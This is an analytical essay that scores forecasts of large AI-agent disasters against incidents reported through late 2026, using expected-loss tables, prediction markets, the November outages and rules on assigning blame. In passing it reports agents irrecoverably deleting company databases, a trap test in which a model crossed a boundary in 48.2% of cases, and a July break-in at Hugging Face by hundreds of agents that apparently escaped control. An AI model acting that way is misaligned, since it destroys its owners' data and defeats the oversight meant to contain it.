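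The table below uses the formula for expected loss to illustrate what such a combination could do. Its numbers are invented and start from the earlier example of 100 million sessions. Suppose better models halve the chance of a mistake, and people respond by running ten times as many sessions and giving agents access to a hundred times as much value. Suppose also that one session in 100,000 has access to a thousand times the average value, with no usable backup. The last three rows cover these exposed sessions, which the rows above exclude.

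| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a year | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Chance of a destructive mistake | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Average value within reach | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Share not recovered | 10% | 10% |
| Events a year | 100 | 500 |
| Average loss per event | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly loss | $500,000 | $250 million |
| Exposed sessions a year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
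| Largest possible single loss | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Chance of at least one mistake in an exposed session | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The yearly loss grows 500-fold even though the chance of a mistake in each session halves. The largest possible loss rises from $50 million to $5 billion (7.7 to 9.7 on the logarithmic scale), passing a $1 billion threshold, and the chance of a mistake in an exposed session during the year rises fivefold. To keep the yearly loss at $500,000, the chance of a mistake per session would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in a billion, instead of halving. The improvement from Sol to Astra on the computer-use test was about ninefold. Even a thousandfold improvement would not reduce the size of the $5 billion loss, though it would make that loss less likely.

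The hundredfold growth in reach matters most, and nobody seems to have measured how much reach has actually grown. Greater ability could increase reach because owners trust better agents with more valuable systems, and because better agents can get into systems nobody gave them access to.

### When access and ability rise together

Limited ability doesn't explain the small losses at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, because each agent could delete the whole database. It better explains why an ordinary agent of early 2025 would have struggled to move through another company's servers.

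The July attack can't show how much each factor contributed, because the agents had both unusual ability and unusual circumstances. Suppose the level of a loss is

**L = a + b × access + c × ability**

If ability rises by one unit whenever access does, we can estimate only the sum *b + c* from the data. An explanation based only on access will then fit the cases as well as one based only on ability. The formula also assumes that the two effects add up, but ability probably matters more when access is wide.

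Separating the effect of limited ability from other explanations requires comparing different models under the same conditions. The attack offers a partial comparison, since agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model took the same test, and the unreleased model did most of the damage. But OpenAI may have run more copies of that model, so it would be more useful to compare damage per agent.

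OpenAI has since run a more controlled comparison, using a version of the same cybersecurity test with a trap. Tenten reports that Sol crossed the boundary in 48.2% of cases and Astra, the more able model, in none. The trap measures whether a model tries to cross a boundary, not how far it could get afterwards, so it does not directly test the ceiling claim, even though Astra's better result might seem to contradict it. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

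## Scoring the forecasts against the record

By December 2026, nobody had shown that an AI agent caused 100 deaths or a $1 billion loss. But two outages in November each cost more than $1 billion, according to one estimate, and a member of the US cabinet blamed AI. If he was right, a forecast of an early AI disaster has already come true.

### Outcomes so far

Two of the forecasting questions have official results, and both were about attacks before 2025. The question by dschwarz and will_aldred was about a $1 billion infrastructure disaster. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved No. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) also resolved No, after 132 forecasters put the chance below 1%. Nearly everyone expected these results, so they favour neither camp.

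The question closest to a typical mishap is Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* Its example is a Claude Code agent meant to answer customers' questions that irrecoverably deletes an important database. To resolve yes, the company must be worth over $10 billion, and the damage must exceed $1 billion, bankrupt the company or halve its market value. In April 2026, seven traders had put the odds at 21%.

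The highest thresholds come from a survey of experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, these estimates cover the period to 2030 and assume business as usual. If the 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the experts' estimates don't imply a chance that high.

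| Forecast | Threshold | Odds when made | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dschwarz and will_aldred, AI cyberattack on infrastructure | $1 billion | 1% | End of 2024 | Resolved No |
| Metaculus, major cyberattack using language models | No dollar figure | Under 1% | End of 2024 | Resolved No |
| Manifold, AI incident | $1 billion or 100 lives | 15% in April 2025 | End of 2025 | No qualifying event |
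| Manifold, AI incident | $1 billion or 100 lives | 34% in April 2025 | End of 2026 | No clear case; dispute over the November outages |
| Manifold, loss of control | $100 million | 25% in May 2026 | End of 2026 | No proven loss of that size |
| Manifold, agent harms a major company | $1 billion, bankruptcy or halved value | 21% in April 2026 | End of 2026 | No qualifying event |
| Cotra, unrecoverable loss of control | Beyond the US military's power to stop | 0.5% in January 2026 | End of 2026 | Has not happened |
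| Manifold, Carlini's question | $1 billion or 1,000 deaths within three days | About 15% | 2027 | No qualifying event |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, 18 kinds of risk | $100 billion or a million deaths | Over 10% each | 2030 | Open |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | $1 billion or 100 deaths | 75% in January 2025 | End of 2031 | Open; 80% in October 2025 |
| Metaculus, larger malfunction | $200 billion or 1,000 deaths | 25% in about January 2025 | End of 2031 | Open; 40% in October 2025 |

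By the end of October 2025, the odds in Manifold's $1 billion market had fallen to 8% for 2025 and 25% for 2026. One trader wrote that such an incident "already has" happened but didn't name one (Manifold).

Jacob Falkencrone, an investment strategist at the bank Saxo, made a far more extreme prediction for 2026, without giving odds. In *Dumb AI triggers trillion-dollar clean-up*, he described small mistakes by AI agents growing into a market crash, accounting scandals and a trillion-dollar repair bill, but nothing close to that has happened.

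### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world for nearly 24 hours. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports estimates by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group of about $7 billion for the Microsoft outage (level 9.8 on the logarithmic scale) and $1.9 billion for the ground stop (level 9.3). The Microsoft estimate works out to about $17 for each of the 420 million people affected. Many of them presumably caught up on their work later, which would reduce the loss, but even $2.40 each would total more than $1 billion.

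Three days after the ground stop, JPMorgan Chase had problems with payments and online banking. That evening the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that he believed "it's the SI", short for superintelligence. Yet he also called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, notes that Mullin relied on a technology contact he wouldn't name, who theorized that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm slower systems. Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he had the same intuition and doubted the companies were being fully candid, but he offered no proof.

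None of the three organisations blamed AI. The FAA said a flood of data had destabilised old equipment at 17 of its 22 control centres, though it was still looking for the root cause. Microsoft blamed a bug introduced in July, along with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and ruled out AI agents. Chase blamed a software bug.

The evidence for an indirect role is better. AI models have found so many security flaws that companies are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff on this work. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner said botched fixes were linked to the bank outages and to one at the National Security Agency. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, Microsoft's bug was also in a fix, but there is no sign that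 AI had found the flaw the fix was meant to repair.

The outages with the best evidence of an AI role are therefore not the ones with billion-dollar estimates. Even if they had been that expensive, the Metaculus question would stay open, because finding a real flaw isn't a malfunction. Manifold's rule requires the AI's own decisions, actions or output to cause the incident directly, which is hard to argue when people chose and installed the fix. On present evidence, the November outages shouldn't count as an AI disaster. That would change if investigators found, for example, that an agent had put Microsoft's bug into the live system without human review.

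### How much a quiet period proves

In January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was a 75% chance of a $1 billion or 100-death malfunction before 2032, seven years away. If the risk stays constant, with λ as the expected number of disasters a year, then

**1 − e^(−7λ) = 0.75, so λ = ln 4 / 7 ≈ 0.2**

The chance of getting through the 1.95 years to December 2026 without a disaster is e^(−0.198 × 1.95), or about 68%. So even if the 75% forecast was exactly right, having no disaster by now was more likely than having one. The chance of no disaster is higher still if the risk grows over time. For example, if λ doubles every year and the seven-year total stays at 75%, the chance of no disaster in the first two years is about 97%.

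The forecast should still fall a little as time passes. Someone who still assumes a constant rate should now give about 63% for the remaining five years. Instead, the Metaculus median rose to 80% by October 2025, with only six more forecasters. Some forecasters had presumably become more worried.

The Manifold forecast for 2026 is a sharper test because its deadline is so close. Suppose that in April 2025 somebody was torn equally between the market's 34% and a sceptic's 2%. If the rest of December stays quiet, Bayes' rule (multiply each view's starting weight by the probability it gave to what happened) yields

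**0.5 × 0.66 : 0.5 × 0.98 ≈ 40 : 60**

This person should lean slightly towards the sceptic. A disaster would have moved them to about 94:6 against the sceptic. At the same yearly rates, it would take nearly ten years without a disaster to reach 90:10 in the sceptic's favour.

The negative result for 2025 isn't extra evidence, since the 34% forecast already covered that year. The other questions add little, because a single large disaster could have settled several of them at once. The 34% may also have been a poor measure of what anyone believed. It was the same in April and July 2025, so probably few people were paying attention.

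### From small losses to large ones

The record of small losses could say something about the chance of a large one, if the two are connected. Many kinds of disaster follow a *power law*, in which the number of events falls by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in size. A pseudonymous Manifold user, Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, gives plagues, wars and financial disasters as examples and argues for starting from some such curve for deaths caused by AI. The same approach works for dollars. If N losses exceed $10,000, the expected number above a larger sum x is

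**N × (x / $10,000)^(−α)**

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. Here are the results for an assumed 100 losses above $10,000:

| Losses above | Expected number, α = 1 | Expected number, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $1 million | 1 | 10 |
| $100 million | 0.01 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.3 |

Given the same 100 small losses, a $1 billion disaster is either very unlikely or fairly likely, depending on the exponent α, which nobody has measured. If α is 0.5, the chance of no $1 billion loss is still about 73%, so the lack of one doesn't rule out this more dangerous value.

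The middle of the table is a better test. If α is 0.5, we should expect ten losses above $1 million, but no accidental deletion or purchase by an agent has a confirmed loss that large. If every such loss became public with a dollar figure, finding none would be very strong evidence against 0.5. Owners rarely publish amounts, though. If they did so for only one loss in ten, we would expect to see one, and there would be a 37% chance of seeing none.

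A power law also assumes that the same pattern holds for losses of every size, but a loss can't exceed the value an agent can reach, which for most of the known victims was far below $1 billion.

### The same mishap under different rules

A forecast's score can also depend on who gets the blame. On Metaculus, a failure to monitor the AI counts as human negligence and rules an event out. On Manifold, the creator of the $1 billion market told a trader that a case in which people were supposed to check on an AI regularly and didn't would be "a clear YES" (Manifold). The same event could therefore count on Manifold but not on Metaculus.

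Suppose each of the following incidents had cost $2 billion:

| Case | Human carelessness | Metaculus, AI malfunction | Manifold, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Replit used one database for development and live data | Probably excluded | Counts |
| DataTalks.Club | The owner approved the deletion on a mistaken belief | Excluded | Debatable |
| PocketOS | The key could do far more than its job required | Probably excluded | Counts |
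| Amazon | Permissions were too broad, with no second approval | Excluded | Counts if the agent chose the deletion |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI reduced safeguards and missed early signs | Probably excluded | Counts |

On a strict reading, the Metaculus rule would exclude all five incidents, whatever their size. The exclusion is most debatable for PocketOS. The OECD entry stresses the agent's "autonomous decision", while Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points to a key with too many permissions. Both descriptions are accurate. After a $2 billion loss, lawyers would search much harder for a careless person than anyone did at PocketOS, and they would probably find one, so agents could cost companies billions without the question ever resolving Yes.

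Scrooge McDuck uses a sliding scale for a separate set of markets on deaths. The more clearly a human blunder caused an event, the less it counts as an AI disaster. This is closer to how people assign blame, but traders can't tell in advance which events will count. *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* has clearer rules. Damage counts regardless of how closely the agent followed its instructions, provided nobody meant harm, but damage from buggy code that a person approved is excluded. Of the five companies or projects in the table, only Amazon clearly meets the market's size requirement and used its own agent.

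Loose rules can also inflate a score. A Manifold market on 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 adds up deaths over time, including those from self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, so it could resolve Yes even if AI had saved lives overall. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post, describes prediction markets as "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

The $100 million market may have the closest outcome for 2026. OpenAI's search for rogue agents cost more than $500,000 a day in October. At that rate from late July through the end of December, the search would cost about $80 million, and Hugging Face's repairs could add to that. But the daily rate before October is unknown, and the market's rules don't specify whether investigation costs count as damage. The rules also require public documentation by 31 December, so a loss that OpenAI discovered in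 2027 wouldn't count (Manifold).

### Unreliable, funny and harmless

The clumsy-agent forecasts combine three claims, and the record supports them to different degrees.

Agents were unreliable, as predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, judged the scenario's passage on unreliable agents and hilarious failures "broadly accurate", but added that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. This was an easy prediction, though. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) objects that an earlier tracker, which claimed 100% accuracy, had scored predictions that were obvious, very general or already true at publication. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague predictions are more likely to be true.

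The scenario's precise predictions did worse. It predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Overall, AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a stage lasting one year in the scenario would take about a year and a half. Averaging the individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, but nearly half of them concern computing power. If the 65% estimate is right, people will be handing more work to unreliable agents for longer than the scenario suggests.

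Marcus was also right that agents would be unreliable in 2025, but his exception for "very narrow use cases" looked too limited by late 2026, when agents were opening over 40% of pull requests on GitHub.

AI 2027 predicted only that social media would be full of funny stories about agents' failures, and it was right. One agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and another nearly signed an illegal onion contract. Whether a failure was funny depended on whom it affected, and the car-rental customers whose bookings had vanished probably found it less funny.

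The claim of harmlessness is false if it means that nobody gets hurt. People lost files, money and working days, and agents exposed private data at other organisations. If it means only that no accident reaches $1 billion, it has held so far. AI 2027 came closest to such a claim in its line about the end of extreme incidents. In its grading of the 2025 predictions, AI Futures Project concedes a possible counterexample from that year, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it. The grading covers only 2025, so it leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, argued that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

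Lunt's prediction that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027 has probably failed already. The break-in at another company by about 700 agents wasn't hype, and it was scary by most ordinary standards, even if the damage was limited. Max Harms did better, because he expected several advanced agents to have tried to escape by about August 2027, and something much like that happened a year early. He was wrong that hardly anyone outside AI safety would care, since California sued and Australia is preparing a law.

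### The best case for each camp

The best argument for the clumsy-agent camp is how much agents are used. They started about 110 million pull requests in September 2026 alone, and many people ran them with permission checks switched off. If an ordinary mistake could easily turn into a billion-dollar loss, somebody would probably have suffered one by now, and a loss of that size would be hard to hide. In the best-documented database deletions, the data was restored within days. But most sessions never touch anything worth $1 billion. Millions of safe sessions on small projects reveal little about the few agents with access to a bank's or a cloud provider's live systems, and nobody has counted those agents.

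The early-disaster camp can argue that incidents are getting larger and simultaneous failures more likely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring agents, warns that abilities are outpacing reliability and that dependence on a few model providers could cause many losses at once. The replications by Wang and colleagues support the concern about simultaneous failures, because all five models caused harm in the same 18 situations. There is less evidence that incidents are getting larger. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious than earlier intrusions, but accidental deletions have not clearly become more costly.

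The November outages strengthen this camp's case even if AI had nothing to do with them. They suggest that one fault in a widely used service can cost billions of dollars within a day, before backups can help much. An agent with permission to change the service could cause such a fault without being brilliant or malicious. Amazon's engineers had reportedly given an agent such permission on a much less important service in December 2025.
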